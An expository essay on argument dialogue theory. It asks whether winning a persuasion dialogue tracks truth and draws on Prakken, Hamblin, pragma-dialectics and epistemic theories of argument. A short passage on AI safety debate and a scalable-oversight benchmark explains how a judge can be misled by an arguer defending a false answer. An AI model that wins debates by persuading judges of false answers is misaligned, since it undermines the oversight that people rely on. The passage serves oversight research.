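# Whether winning an argument dialogue tracks the truth

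## What it means to win an argument dialogue and what it means to be right

An argument dialogue is an exchange in which parties make claims, challenge them, give reasons, concede points and withdraw claims under stated rules. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006), the computer scientist Henry Prakken traces the study of such exchanges back to medieval times and dates its modern form to two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1990s, some to model legal procedure and others to let software agents argue out their disagreements. In most of these systems, one party can win. Whether the winner is also right is a separate question, and it matters when people rely on the result, as courts do. AI developers would also rely on it under a proposal called AI safety debate, in which two AI systems argue before a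 weaker judge and the verdict is used to supervise or train them.

The philosopher Douglas Walton sorted dialogues by their goals. In a negotiation, the parties try to reach a deal; in a deliberation, they try to decide what to do; and in an inquiry, they try to increase knowledge. In a persuasion dialogue, they start with a conflict of opinion and try to resolve it by argument. A persuasion dialogue between two parties is a zero-sum game, so if one wins, the other loses.

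### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a later version of his review, describes the parts of such a game. A proponent holds the proposition in dispute, called the topic, and an opponent doubts it. The moves are claiming something, asking why, giving reasons ("this, since that"), conceding a point, retracting a claim, and asking for the other side's view.

Each party also has a set of commitments, the claims it has publicly accepted so far. Every move has a fixed effect on the speaker's set. Claiming or conceding a proposition adds it, retracting it removes it, and asking why changes nothing. Giving reasons adds the reasons and, in some systems, also the conclusion, or the assumption that the reasons support it.

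The protocol determines which moves are legal next, given the dialogue so far. The dialogue ends when no move is legal, and an outcome rule then assigns a winner and a loser. Winning under the dialogue's own rules is called dialectical success. A background logic determines what follows from what, and some systems add fixed knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the statutes in a lawsuit.

The dialogue system does not cover how skilfully the parties play. A strategy is a party's plan for what to do at each point, and a winning strategy is a plan that wins against every possible reply. A party may win a particular dialogue without a winning strategy because the other side missed a good answer.

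### Paul, Olga and the car

In Prakken's running example, Paul and Olga argue about whether Paul's car is safe. Paul first claims that it is, which adds "safe" to his commitments. Olga asks why, and Paul answers that the car has an airbag, which adds "airbag" to his commitments. Olga concedes this, which adds "airbag" to her commitments too, but she claims that the car is not safe. When Paul asks why not, she replies that newspapers have recently reported airbags expanding without cause.

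Paul grants that the newspapers printed this but denies that it proves anything, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Logicians call this an undercutting counterargument, which attacks the step from premise to conclusion without disputing the premise. Olga does not contest the point, but argues that the car is still not safe because its maximum speed is very high. Paul then retracts his claim that the car is safe.

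Under the usual rules, Paul and Olga both end the dialogue committed to the claims that the car has an airbag and that the newspapers ran the reports. Paul is also committed to the claim that newspapers are unreliable, and Olga to the claims that the car is not safe and that its maximum speed is very high. These are the minimum commitments, and some systems would add more.

Paul's last move only removed "safe" from the record. In ordinary English he admits that he was wrong, but in the formal version he never accepts that the car is unsafe or that Olga is right about its speed. Olga never answered the charge that newspapers are unreliable. Neither of them looked up a crash test, inspected the airbag, or asked whether a high top speed makes a car dangerous if the driver keeps to the limit. Had Paul thought of that last question in time, the dialogue would have continued and he might have won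 it, even though the car would have been the same.

### Who decides

The dispute ends there only in a system for what Prakken calls pure persuasion, where the parties' own commitments determine the outcome. The proponent wins if everyone in the dispute ends up committed to the topic, the opponent wins if nobody does, and the dialogue stops as soon as either happens. After Paul's retraction nobody is committed to "safe", so Olga wins. But if the pair had also made "the car is not safe" a topic, with Olga as its proponent, that dispute would still be open, because Paul has not conceded it.

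In pure persuasion, a party who never gives in cannot lose. In *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, Prakken (2008) describes the parties as having full control of the outcome, because nobody can force them to admit a mistake. Many protocols also let a doubter keep asking "why?" of each new reason indefinitely. Walton and Erik Krabbe, whose 1995 book is the standard work on these dialogues, end their game after an agreed number of turns, and it can then finish without a winner.

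Prakken's other category is conflict resolution, in which something besides the parties' commitments, usually a third party, decides the outcome. In court, the parties have to persuade the judge rather than each other. A proponent can therefore lose while still holding his claim, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence to the last day of the trial.

A judge's verdict raises its own difficulties, as an imaginary lawsuit in Prakken's paper illustrates. A plaintiff demands 500 euros under a contract. The defendant replies that he was insane when he agreed to it and produces a court document as proof. The plaintiff offers a laboratory report that the document is forged, but the judge excludes the report because it arrived after the written phase of the case. The plaintiff then argues that even if the defendant was insane, there was no way to know, since he looked normal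 throughout. The judge finds this insufficient, because the plaintiff might have known if he had checked the court's register, and denies the claim. If the laboratory was right, the defendant has won with a forged document even though the judge followed the rules at every step.

Procedures also need a rule for ties, which lawyers call the burden of persuasion. It determines which party loses an issue when the evidence is balanced, so a party can lose with a case exactly as good as the winner's.

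A win in pure persuasion shows what the loser was willing to keep defending, while a win decided by a third party shows how that judge responded to the material the procedure allowed. Either kind of winner may also be right, but how often that happens has to be established case by case.

### Commitment and belief

None of these rules mentions what the parties believe. Prakken assumes no relation between a party's commitments and beliefs. For example, an accused person may defend his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Honest people also grant points they don't believe for the sake of argument.

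From the start, Hamblin preferred to build on what people accept in public. In a passage that appears in *A dialogue model of belief*, he described a speaker's store of commitments as "a kind of persona of beliefs", which need not match the speaker's real ones. Part of the case for using commitments is practical. If a protocol allowed parties to assert only what they believed, someone would have to check, but beliefs are private, and people conceal them and are sometimes mistaken about their own. The problem is just as bad for software agents, since a programmer may have no way to establish what another programmer's agent "believes". Commitments are on the record, so anyone can check a move against them.

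They can also help an opponent challenge a liar. In a cross-examination that Prakken uses as an example, a witness testifies that the suspect was at home with the witness on the day in question. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and the witness says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks whether all students are away during the summer holiday. The prosecutor can challenge the testimony by pointing to public answers that are hard to reconcile, without knowing what the witness believes.

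A consistent liar is harder to catch than one who contradicts himself. If a guilty defendant and an innocent one make exactly the same moves against the same prosecution, their commitments match at every step, and any rule that decides the outcome from the record alone must give both the same result. The innocent defendant can do better only if innocence changes the exchange, perhaps through an alibi that a guilty person could not produce or a question that a guilty person could not safely answer. Much of the disagreement about whether argument leads to the truth is about how reliably such differences appear.

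### Three things "right" can mean

Like "winning", "right" is unclear until we specify a standard. In the plainest sense, Paul is right if his claim that his car is safe is true, regardless of what either speaker knows.

A weaker standard is whether a conclusion has the best support from everything the parties know between them. Black and Hunter use this benchmark in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*. They design dialogues for cooperative settings such as medicine, where two agents hold different pieces of knowledge, and compare each outcome with the one that a single agent holding both sets of beliefs would reach. The agents could pool everything at the start, but privacy restrictions may prevent this, and sharing very large stores of knowledge may require too much communication. The benchmark is demanding, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. Two doctors who both rely on the same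 mistaken guideline can combine all they know, reason correctly and still reach a false diagnosis.

The remaining standard is acceptability, by which a conclusion is right if the parties come to share it. Walton and Krabbe define a conflict as resolved when everyone has the same view of the proposition at issue.

The parties' agreement can differ from what their pooled information supports, just as that information can differ from the truth. Prakken shows this by replaying the quarrel over the car under a stricter protocol designed by Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud. Paul now believes that the car has an airbag, that an airbag makes it safe, and that the newspaper reports do not make it unsafe. Olga believes that the reports are true and that they do make the car unsafe. All these beliefs carry equal weight. Under the protocol, Olga must follow a cautious policy, accepting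 any claim she can construct an argument for unless she can construct a stronger one against it. She may reason from Paul's commitments as well as her own beliefs.

Paul claims that the car is safe. The claim becomes one of his commitments, so Olga can use the claim itself as an argument that the car is safe. Her own argument that the car is unsafe is only as strong as this one, so she has to concede at once. They now agree that the car is safe, even though their combined beliefs contain equally good arguments on both sides and do not support that conclusion. Prakken explains that a player in this system can sometimes force an opinion on the other just by stating it. One simple repair he suggests is to let the parties reason only from their own beliefs and commitments.

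A claim that some form of dialogue "gets it right" therefore means little until its author picks one of the three standards. In pure persuasion, a proponent wins only by securing agreement, so acceptability is almost automatic. Logicians can prove theorems about whether the pooled information supports an outcome. Checking for truth usually requires counting correct outcomes in disputes where somebody already knows the answer.

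### Measuring whether winners are right

Truth-tracking is how often the winning side is right, compared with a stated baseline. In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, the proponent is right in 100 and wrong in 100. The proponent wins 80 of the disputes in which they are right and 60 of those in which they are wrong.

| | Proponent wins | Opponent wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent is right | 80 | 20 | 100 |
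| Proponent is wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

An advocate of the procedure could truthfully report that proponents with a good case win 80% of the time, even though the winner is right in 120 of the 200 disputes (80 + 40), or 60%. Someone who hears only that the proponent won should put the chance that the proponent is right at 80 in 140, or about 57%. That is barely above the 50% chance before the dialogue, because proponents win 70% of all these disputes, mostly for reasons unconnected with being right. An opponent's win is rarer and is stronger evidence, since the opponent is right in 40 of those 60 cases, or 67%.

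These figures also depend on how often proponents are right. If the two win rates stay the same but proponents are right in only 40 of the 200 disputes, they win 32 disputes when they are right and 96 when they are wrong. The proponent is then right in only a quarter of the disputes that proponents win, and the winner is right in 48% of all disputes.

Whether 60% is good depends on the alternative. It is better than a coin toss, but suppose the judge would answer 65% of the same 200 questions correctly without a debate. That is 130 right answers instead of 120. A judge who sets aside their own view and follows the debate therefore makes ten more mistakes than one who never heard it, and the debate also takes everyone's time.

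*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), which compares methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, points out that an unaided judge is often too easy a baseline to beat. If only the debaters have read the passage that a question is about, the judge learns something just by hearing them quote it, so accuracy may rise even if the debate itself adds nothing. High accuracy can also mislead, because a judge who believes whatever an AI system volunteers will score well as long as the system happens to be honest. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who simply believed it would have scored very well without supervising it at all.

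Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much better an arguer does by defending the true answer than by defending the false one. They take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the arguer's answer when it is true, and subtract the logarithm of that probability when it is false. If the judge believes a truthful arguer with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Any score above zero means that the arguer does better by defending the true answer.

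Each side can win more often when it is right even if the dialogue is not very accurate. In the 200 disputes, the proponent wins 80 times when right and 60 when wrong, and the opponent wins 40 times when right and 20 when wrong. Both therefore have a reason to prefer the true side, but the right side wins only 120 of the disputes, and the judge would still do better to decide alone.

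## The view that a persuasion dialogue settles a dispute and nothing more

To measure how often the winners of arguments are right, someone has to know the right answers. In most real arguments nobody does, or at least nobody whom both sides would trust. Several influential theorists of argument concluded that truth is the wrong standard for a persuasion dialogue. On their view, people use such a dialogue to settle a difference of opinion, and settling it doesn't establish whether the opinion they settled on is true.

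### Hamblin's three sets of criteria

Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, described three sets of criteria by which people judge an argument to be good. Alethic criteria require true premises, epistemic criteria require premises that someone knows to be true, and dialectical criteria require only premises that someone accepts. Each set has further requirements, which are listed side by side in McMaster University course notes on the book.

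| | Alethic | Epistemic | Dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | True | Known to be true | Accepted |
| Step to the conclusion | Reasonably immediate | Clear | Of an accepted kind |
| Unstated premises | Of a kind that speakers may omit | Taken for granted | Accepted as omissible |
| Conclusion, without the argument | No requirement | In doubt | Not accepted |

Circular arguments show why truth is not enough. If Paul's car is safe, "The car is safe, so the car is safe" has a true premise, and its conclusion follows immediately. The argument is still useless to Olga, who doubts that the car is safe. The alethic criteria cannot explain why, but the epistemic criteria can, because they require a premise that somebody knows and a conclusion that would otherwise be in doubt, and the same sentence cannot be both.

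Criteria that judge an argument by what is known must refer to somebody's knowledge. If John Smith argues silently with himself, Hamblin says, they refer to what John Smith knows and doubts. Usually, however, one person argues to convince another, and the two may know different things. People also have to argue about many matters on which they have only beliefs. *Wittgenstein's Influence on Hamblin's Concept of 'Dialectical'* (Johnson 2010) quotes the passage where Hamblin turns from knowledge to acceptance. An argument that moves from accepted premises to a conclusion by an accepted kind of inference may or may not be good by the standard of truth, but Hamblin says it is certainly good in another sense, one "much more germane to the practical application of logical principles".

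Hamblin expected "puristic logicians" to accuse him of lowering his sights, and he answered that one purpose of argument is to convince. Suppose Olga wants Paul to give up his claim and learns that he already thinks fast cars are dangerous. She can argue from that premise whether or not it is true, and by Paul's standards the argument is good. If she starts from something he rejects, she will not convince him, even if her reasoning is valid. Hamblin did not count every means of convincing people as argument, and he conceded that logic might not cover threats, water torture or hypnotism. He thought reasoning from what the other person concedes is different because people can judge it by rational standards.

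Hamblin's best-known remark on the subject is that truth and validity are "onlookers' concepts", which only someone with a God's-eye view could apply. An argument may be acceptable to one party and not to another, so an appraisal depends on whose acceptance the appraiser has in mind. Hamblin argues that anyone who tries to judge the matter from outside still has to judge it from a position of their own. On this account, an engineer who interrupts Paul and Olga to announce that the car is unsafe has joined the argument as a third party, with premises that the other two may or may not accept.

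Žagar (2021), in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, infers from this remark that only the parties can decide which arguments are acceptable. Earlier in the same chapter, *Fallacies: Do We 'Use' Them or 'Commit' Them?*, he concludes that there is no universal truth. Hamblin's argument supports only the weaker claim that an adjudicator has to rely on their own beliefs and can therefore be wrong. Two parties who agree can also be wrong. If the engineer has crash-test results and the couple have only a newspaper, the engineer's opinion is the better guide to whether the car is safe, even though it is one more opinion. Hamblin also allowed that an argument's merits might differ depending on whether it is judged by acceptance or by truth, which leaves truth available as a standard.

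### Logic as a limit on what people may say

Hamblin criticized formal logicians for using proof as their model of argument. A proof is impersonal and ignores context, and anyone who understands it is supposed to have to accept it. Johnson (2011) reports in *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies* that Hamblin thought it "totally misleading to take such a proof as a model of rational argument". Hamblin proposed studying rule-governed dialogue instead.

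Logic still matters in such a dialogue because it restricts what people can say after accepting certain claims. Mackenzie, who attended Hamblin's seminar from 1968, gives an example in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011). Someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not deny or question that Socrates is mortal, and must agree that he is if the other speaker asks. But they can take back either premise and are then free to doubt the conclusion again. Logic can therefore show a speaker that the two premises and the denial of the conclusion are inconsistent, but not which of the three to give up.

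### Persuasion and inquiry

Walton and Krabbe gave theorists another reason not to judge a persuasion dialogue by whether it reaches the truth. They classify dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each of them wants, and what they want together. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, summarise the six types: information-seeking, inquiry, persuasion, negotiation, deliberation and eristic dialogue. In information-seeking, one person asks another who probably knows the answer. An eristic dialogue is a quarrel in which people vent grievances as a substitute for fighting. In an inquiry, nobody knows the answer at the start and the participants work together to find it, whereas a persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion.

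Inquiry and persuasion have different standards of success. Suppose a panel meets to find out why a warehouse burned down. If its members agree on the wrong cause, they have failed, because they still don't know why it burned. Now suppose two fire experts have already given opposite explanations. If one persuades the other of the wrong cause, their conflict of opinion is still resolved. On Walton and Krabbe's classification, the persuasion has achieved its purpose, and a critic who calls it a failure is applying the standard for an inquiry.

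This is a fair point about what finishes a persuasion dialogue, but it doesn't make truth irrelevant. McBurney and Parsons object to saying that a dialogue has a goal, since only the participants can have goals. People enter negotiations to make a deal, but also to delay one, gather information, or send a signal to somebody outside the room. Similarly, the fire experts may be arguing because each wants to know what caused the fire. Real conversations also change type. A buyer asks a seller for information, the seller tries to persuade the buyer that some feature is important, and then they haggle. Whatever the experts want, the people who will work in the next warehouse need them to find the true cause.

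### The critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a fuller version of the view, called pragma-dialectics. Tindale (1996) quotes van Eemeren's definition of argumentation as part of a discussion "designed to resolve a difference of opinion between two or more language users". Garssen and van Laar (2010) describe and defend the ideal form of such a discussion, the critical discussion, in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*.

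The protagonist defends a standpoint, and the antagonist doubts it. In the opening stage they agree on their starting points, which include propositions that neither will question during the discussion. Only these propositions can serve as premises without support. The antagonist then tests the standpoint by asking critical questions about it or the reasons for it, by asking what the protagonist means, or by arguing for the opposite. The antagonist can also object that a move is fallacious, which in this theory means that it obstructs the testing. They resolve the dispute only when they agree on the outcome, which means that either the antagonist accepts the standpoint or the protagonist withdraws it.

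If Paul and Olga had agreed at the outset that newspapers are reliable on technical matters, Paul could not have dismissed the airbag reports as he did. He would have needed another answer, or the two could have discussed the reliability of newspapers separately, since starting points are fixed only for the duration of a particular discussion.

The parties may choose any propositions they like as starting points, which the philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel regard as a serious fault. They have less freedom over rules, including the forms of argument they will allow. Each rule must be one that the parties accept, and it must also help them resolve their differences through criticism, a property that van Eemeren and Grootendorst call problem validity. Two brothers might agree that the elder always has the last word, but this rule would end quarrels by cutting criticism short, so it lacks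 problem validity. A rule that either brother may demand evidence for any claim would help them criticise each other, but it cannot resolve their differences if one of them refuses to accept it.

Garssen and van Laar apply these tests to a common form of argument, in which someone recommends an action because its consequences would be better than those of not acting. The form comes with standard questions, such as whether the consequences are preferable. Two people who both judge practical matters by consequences can use those questions to find mistakes in a proposal, so the form has problem validity for them. The form might lack problem validity for people who decide such matters only by duty. Its merit doesn't depend on whether weighing consequences is the correct way to decide or leads to the best decision.

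Pragma-dialecticians therefore require much more than agreement. If the parties reach agreement by forms of argument that do not promote criticism, Garssen and van Laar call the result a pseudo-resolution at most. But pragma-dialecticians do not require true premises, for a reason close to Hamblin's. People need argument most where they have no agreed way of telling what is true. If only known truths could serve as premises, somebody would have to say which statements qualify, and on a contested matter the parties disagree about that. Many disputes are also about what to do. Two councillors can argue well or badly about whether to close a road, but Garssen and van Laar think it a stretch to call "the council should close the road" true.

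### The debt to Popper

Karl Popper supervised Hamblin's doctorate, and Popper's philosophy, critical rationalism, is also the background to pragma-dialectics. Critical rationalists assume that people can be wrong about anything, even what seems most obvious to them. They reject the principle that every belief needs a sufficient justification, because each justifying reason would need a reason of its own. The philosopher Hans Albert argued that this chain of reasons must go on forever, stop at a claim that nobody is allowed to question, or circle back to the claim it was meant to support. He named the problem after Baron Münchhausen, who boasted of pulling himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

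Critical rationalists look for errors instead of foundations. In pragma-dialectics, a protagonist still gives reasons for a standpoint, but does so to answer the antagonist's criticism, and so can stop on reaching something the antagonist already accepts. The search for errors also explains the preference for public commitments over private beliefs, since people cannot criticise an expectation that its owner has never stated. Popper pointed out that once someone has put a theory into words, other people can refute it and its author can survive to think of a better one.

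Popper, however, wanted criticism to lead to true theories. Garssen and van Laar say outright that pragma-dialectics does not share this aim. They agree that a critical discussion may be useful to someone who wants to know whether a standpoint is true, but they do not consider this its goal. The difference matters in practice because an experiment can contradict a prediction that every scientist involved expected to succeed, while a mistake that both parties to a critical discussion accept as a starting point will survive unless one of them later questions it.

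### What the winner has won

On this view, a protagonist who wins has defended a standpoint against one antagonist who accepted certain starting points and raised certain objections. Another antagonist might accept fewer starting points or raise more objections. Hamblin likewise held that no argument settles a dispute once and for all.

The result can still be useful to someone who took no part. Garssen and van Laar imagine an outsider who looks at two discussions, one in which someone defends a claim and one in which someone defends its opposite. The outsider accepts the starting points of both, which include everything the outsider considers relevant. The parties make every move the outsider would have wanted, and nobody breaks a rule. If the defence of the claim succeeds and the defence of its opposite fails, the outsider can be expected, other things being equal, to prefer the claim.

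Those conditions are demanding, and Olga's win over Paul does not meet them for every listener. A listener who thinks that a high top speed is dangerous only if the driver uses it would have wanted Paul to say so. Paul never did, so his retraction gives that listener no reason to think the car unsafe. Even when all the conditions hold, the outsider learns only which claim fares better by their own standards. Some theorists also claim that rules of this kind lead to the truth in the long run, but that needs a separate argument.

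### Why software designers liked it

Designers of software agents, programs that act on their own and deal with other programs, had practical reasons to adopt this approach. Arcol, an agent communication language that France Télécom developed in the early 1990s, allowed an agent to tell another only what it believed. Outsiders have no uniform way to determine what an agent believes, so the computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments agents make to one another instead.

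A rule about commitments is much easier to enforce. In an example from McBurney and Parsons, an agent that has asserted a proposition must retract it before asserting its negation. Each agent's commitments go into a database that all the others can read, so a simple program can detect a breach. Many of Hamblin's rules already had this form. In one of his systems, when a speaker asks whether something is the case, a different speaker must go next and answer yes, no or "I'm not sure".

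A settlement can also be worth having for its own sake. Agents usually enter a dialogue to pursue some wider objective, so McBurney and Parsons let commitments extend to actions outside the dialogue. For example, an agent that makes an offer in a commercial negotiation may be expressing willingness to trade on those terms later. Both agents' owners can then consult the same record to see what was offered.

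The record of a persuasion dialogue only lets readers check that the agents followed the rules. Suppose two delivery agents disagree about whether a bridge is open, and one persuades the other that it is. Anyone can confirm from the record that both agents ended up committed to the claim and that neither contradicted itself along the way, but the bridge may still be closed.

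## The view that argument should be judged by truth or justified belief

If the two delivery agents are wrong about the bridge, the driver who relies on them will reach a barrier, however well they argued. Philosophers who hold the epistemic theory of argument therefore judge arguments by what they contribute to knowledge. Lumer (2026), in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, says the standard product of an argument is knowledge, or at least a justified belief that is probable or close to the truth. He objects to theories that aim at consensus because people can follow the rules of those theories and still agree on a false and unjustified belief.

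### Truth and justification

Epistemic theorists agree that an argument should improve what people believe, but they differ over what counts as an improvement. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman defends what he calls veritism, which compares social practices by how far they lead people to true beliefs instead of error or ignorance. On a yes-or-no question, he measures this by a person's confidence in the true answer. If Paul's car is unsafe and an argument raises Olga's confidence that it is unsafe from 0.4 to 0.7, she gains 0.3. If the argument lowers her confidence to 0.2, she loses 0.2. A good practice of arguing produces gains on average.

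John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that an argument is good to the extent that its premises make it rational to believe its conclusion (Siegel 2023, *Arguing with Arguments*). The conclusion does not have to be true. In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, Siegel and Biro (2010) say they hope that a good argument has a true conclusion, but accept that people are sometimes justified in believing a falsehood.

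The same argument can be good by one standard and bad by the other. Suppose a garage tests Paul's brakes with a gauge that has always been accurate, but that morning the gauge sticks. The mechanic shows Olga the reading, and she concludes that the brakes work. Her belief is justified but false. She has heard a good argument by Siegel's standard, but it has left her worse off by Goldman's. Trusting accurate gauges is still a good practice by Goldman's standard. If she had decided from a horoscope that the brakes were faulty, her belief would have been true but unjustified.

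### Lumer's checklist

Lumer asks for both truth and justification, and he explains in more detail than the others how an argument provides them. He begins with general principles about when a claim is true or probable. For example, a claim is true if true premises logically imply it, or if somebody has correctly verified it. An arguer applies a principle to a particular claim and asserts that its conditions hold. The listener can then check each premise and, if they all hold, see that the claim must be true. Lumer calls this guided recognition, because listeners convince themselves.

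Lumer requires a deductive argument to have true premises that logically imply the conclusion. Somebody must also be able to justifiably believe the premises without yet having a justified belief in the conclusion, which rules out circular arguments. Besides meeting these conditions on the argument itself, an arguer who wants to rationally convince a particular person needs premises that the person already knows to be true and steps that the person can follow.

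Johnson (1998), in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument*, defends the requirement that premises be true, but gives an example that makes it look too strict. Someone begins by saying that all major cities held new year parties with fireworks, then argues that everyone should help to heal the earth. If Tokyo and Madrid held no such party, a premise is false, but a sensible reader need not reject the argument. Lumer can answer this case by deleting the premise about fireworks, since he also asks arguers to leave out superfluous premises.

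One of Lumer's examples shows how easily a false premise can go unnoticed. To illustrate the principle about verification, he argues that Socrates was mortal because Plato, in the *Phaedo*, describes witnessing Socrates' death. But the narrator of the *Phaedo* lists the people who were present and says he thinks Plato was ill. Socrates was mortal, but this is a bad argument for it by Lumer's standard, and a reader could discover that only by checking the *Phaedo*.

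Lumer has other principles for uncertain and practical matters. An argument from expert opinion depends on how often the expert is wrong. An argument for an action depends on its expected utility, the sum of each possible consequence's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose closing a road has an 80% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 20% chance of a harm worth 15. The expected utility is 8 − 3 = 5, so the council should close the road if every alternative has a lower expected utility. This partly answers Garssen and van Laar, who doubt that a practical proposal can be true in the ordinary sense. The councillors can check the arithmetic and the probabilities, but they may still disagree about how bad the harm is.

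### The handsome candidate

In 1992, Biro and Siegel described a case that has been at the centre of their dispute with pragma-dialectics ever since. Two voters believe that the most handsome candidate should win an election, but they disagree about which candidate that is. They discuss it, keep to all the rules, and agree to vote for candidate C. Their reasoning has two premises:

- The most handsome candidate should win.
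- C is the most handsome candidate.

The conclusion that C should win follows logically from the premises. The voters tested only the claim about C's looks. They had adopted the other premise as a starting point, so neither could question it during the discussion. Biro and Siegel call the outcome irrational because the voters have no good reason to choose a candidate by looks.

Siegel and Biro (2006), in *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, add a version in which two white racists discuss whether to vote for a black candidate. One intends to, because the candidate reminds him of his father. His friend then brings up what they both believe about the abilities of black people, and he changes his mind. Under the rules, they have resolved their disagreement in an orderly way, but the argument works only because both men share the prejudice.

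Garssen and van Laar accept that the rules allow the discussion about looks, but reply that the outcome is supposed to depend on the starting points. They argue that a theorist who excluded premises in advance would be taking sides in disputes where people have no agreed test of truth. They leave it to the academic disciplines to assess premises. They deny that this makes their theory relativist, since everyone has to follow the same rules of discussion whatever premises they choose. They would not even rule out the voters' premise, because handsomeness might turn out to be a sign of political strength.

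The answer to the charge of relativism is good, but the suggestion about political strength supports Biro and Siegel's view. If researchers found that handsome candidates governed better, this would be evidence for the voters' premise, and anyone who knew of it would have a reason to vote for C. The voters in the example have no such evidence, and their agreement does not give them a justification.

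Siegel and Biro conclude that their opponents have conceded the main point, which is that an outcome can be reasonable by the rules of pragma-dialectics even if nobody has a good reason to believe it. Garssen and van Laar do concede this, but they don't consider it a defect, because they never claimed that resolving a disagreement proves anything. Siegel and Biro's objection is therefore decisive only against people who think the winner of a discussion that follows the rules is probably right.

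### When both parties reason badly

The voters reasoned correctly from a bad premise. Biro and Siegel also considered people who start from true premises but share a faulty rule of inference, such as the gambler's fallacy. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads five times in a row, and two gamblers accept the rule that a result becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. One plans to bet on heads, but the other points to the five heads and persuades him to bet on tails. They are right about the five heads, but their rule is wrong. Five heads followed by a tail has the same probability as six heads, 1/64, so the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails.

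Garssen and van Laar reply that a rule of inference must also have problem validity, or the agreement is at most a pseudo-resolution. It is unclear whether this excludes the gamblers' rule, because a rule meets the requirement if it promotes criticism from the parties' own point of view, whether or not it helps them gain knowledge. Gamblers who think that luck evens out can use their rule to criticise each other at length, for example by asking whether the coin really came up heads five times, or whether five is enough to make tails due.

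Specialists disagree about what pragma-dialectics implies when both parties accept faulty reasoning. Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, claims that if both parties accept the gambler's fallacy, pragma-dialecticians cannot call it a fallacy. Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, answers that parties who overlook a flaw in their reasoning have reached only a "quasi-resolution" of their difference. He says the same of people who argue that since the street is wet if it rained, and the street is wet, it rained. He adds that quasi-resolutions almost always come to light in hindsight or through an outsider.

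This gives Biro and Siegel most of what they wanted. An outsider who tells the gamblers they reasoned badly is applying a standard neither of them accepted. But Garssen applies such a standard only to inferences. He leaves the question of which premises are true outside the theory of argument because, he argues, no theorist has infallible criteria for identifying true or justified beliefs.

It is hard to see why the line between inferences and premises should matter so much. The gamblers could adopt as a premise the sentence "If a fair coin has come up heads five times, the next toss will probably be tails." They then need only the ordinary rule for inferring B from "if A, then B" and A. Their inference is now valid, and the mistake is in a premise, which Garssen's theory does not cover. By his account they have resolved their difference, although the bet is no better than before.

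Siegel and Biro don't require infallible criteria for true premises, so the lack of such criteria isn't much of a defence either. Elementary probability can show that the gamblers' premise is false.

### Whether criticism needs good reasons

Garssen and van Laar describe argument as "coping with criticism", and Siegel and Biro ask what counts as coping. If it only means answering within the rules, both sides can cope with every criticism without changing their positions. If it means that one side gives in, the theory describes persuasion, whether or not that side should have given in. If it means giving in to the better criticism, the theory needs a standard for what makes one criticism better than another.

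To illustrate the problem, Siegel and Biro consider the claim that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic objects that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another that it has many beautiful canals. The density objection, if true, would refute the claim because it would be a good reason to disbelieve it, while the one about canals is irrelevant. Siegel and Biro infer that criticism always depends on positive reasons, which Popper's followers say they can do without.

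Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, takes this further in reply to Garssen, who had written that surviving a critical discussion is a test a standpoint can pass without being justified. Siegel asks why anyone should then accept the standpoint. He argues that failing the test would be just as uninformative, since someone who denies that good reasons exist has no good reason to reject a claim either. A critic refutes a claim by deriving a consequence from it and showing that the consequence is false. In the Amsterdam example, the critic has to trust the population figures to do this, and if nobody can have a good reason to trust them, the critic hasn't refuted the claim.

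This is a strong objection to Popper, who wrote that "there are no such things as good positive reasons". It is weaker against the pragma-dialectical rules. Garssen and van Laar say they do not deny that people can give good reasons, but object to discussing reasons as if no critic were present. Siegel and Biro reply that the Münchhausen argument, on which pragma-dialecticians rely, would rule out good reasons altogether. A pragma-dialectician could abandon that argument and keep the rules, but would then need to explain what makes a reason good. The case of the gamblers shows that acceptance by both parties is not enough.

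### Why aim at knowledge

A pragma-dialectician might still ask why argument should aim at knowledge instead of agreement. In *Arguing with Arguments*, Siegel answers by distinguishing senses of the word "argument", which can refer to a set of propositions in which some support another, to the act of putting them forward, or to a social exchange. He accepts that people can legitimately evaluate arguments in several ways, including by how well they persuade. But he says the propositional sense is primary, because people aren't arguing unless somebody offers reasons for a claim, and reasons are good when they support the claim.

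Lumer (2023), in *Justifying the Epistemological Theory of Argumentation*, agrees with Siegel's conclusion but thinks that his argument begs the question. Lumer points out that a teacher of rhetoric could define a good reason as one that convinces the audience, and a pragma-dialectician as one that obliges the opponent to agree under the rules. Dictionaries and the history of the word support Siegel's definition, but people can change what a word means, so its present meaning cannot show that knowledge matters more than agreement.

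Lumer argues instead from usefulness. People need true beliefs about many things to find their way in the world and plan successfully, and good arguments help them acquire, check and pass on such beliefs. He grants that other methods are sometimes appropriate. Diplomats may need a joint statement that hides a disagreement, and someone trying to stop a terrorist may have no time for careful reasoning. But he thinks such occasions are much rarer, and that science could not do without arguments that transmit knowledge.

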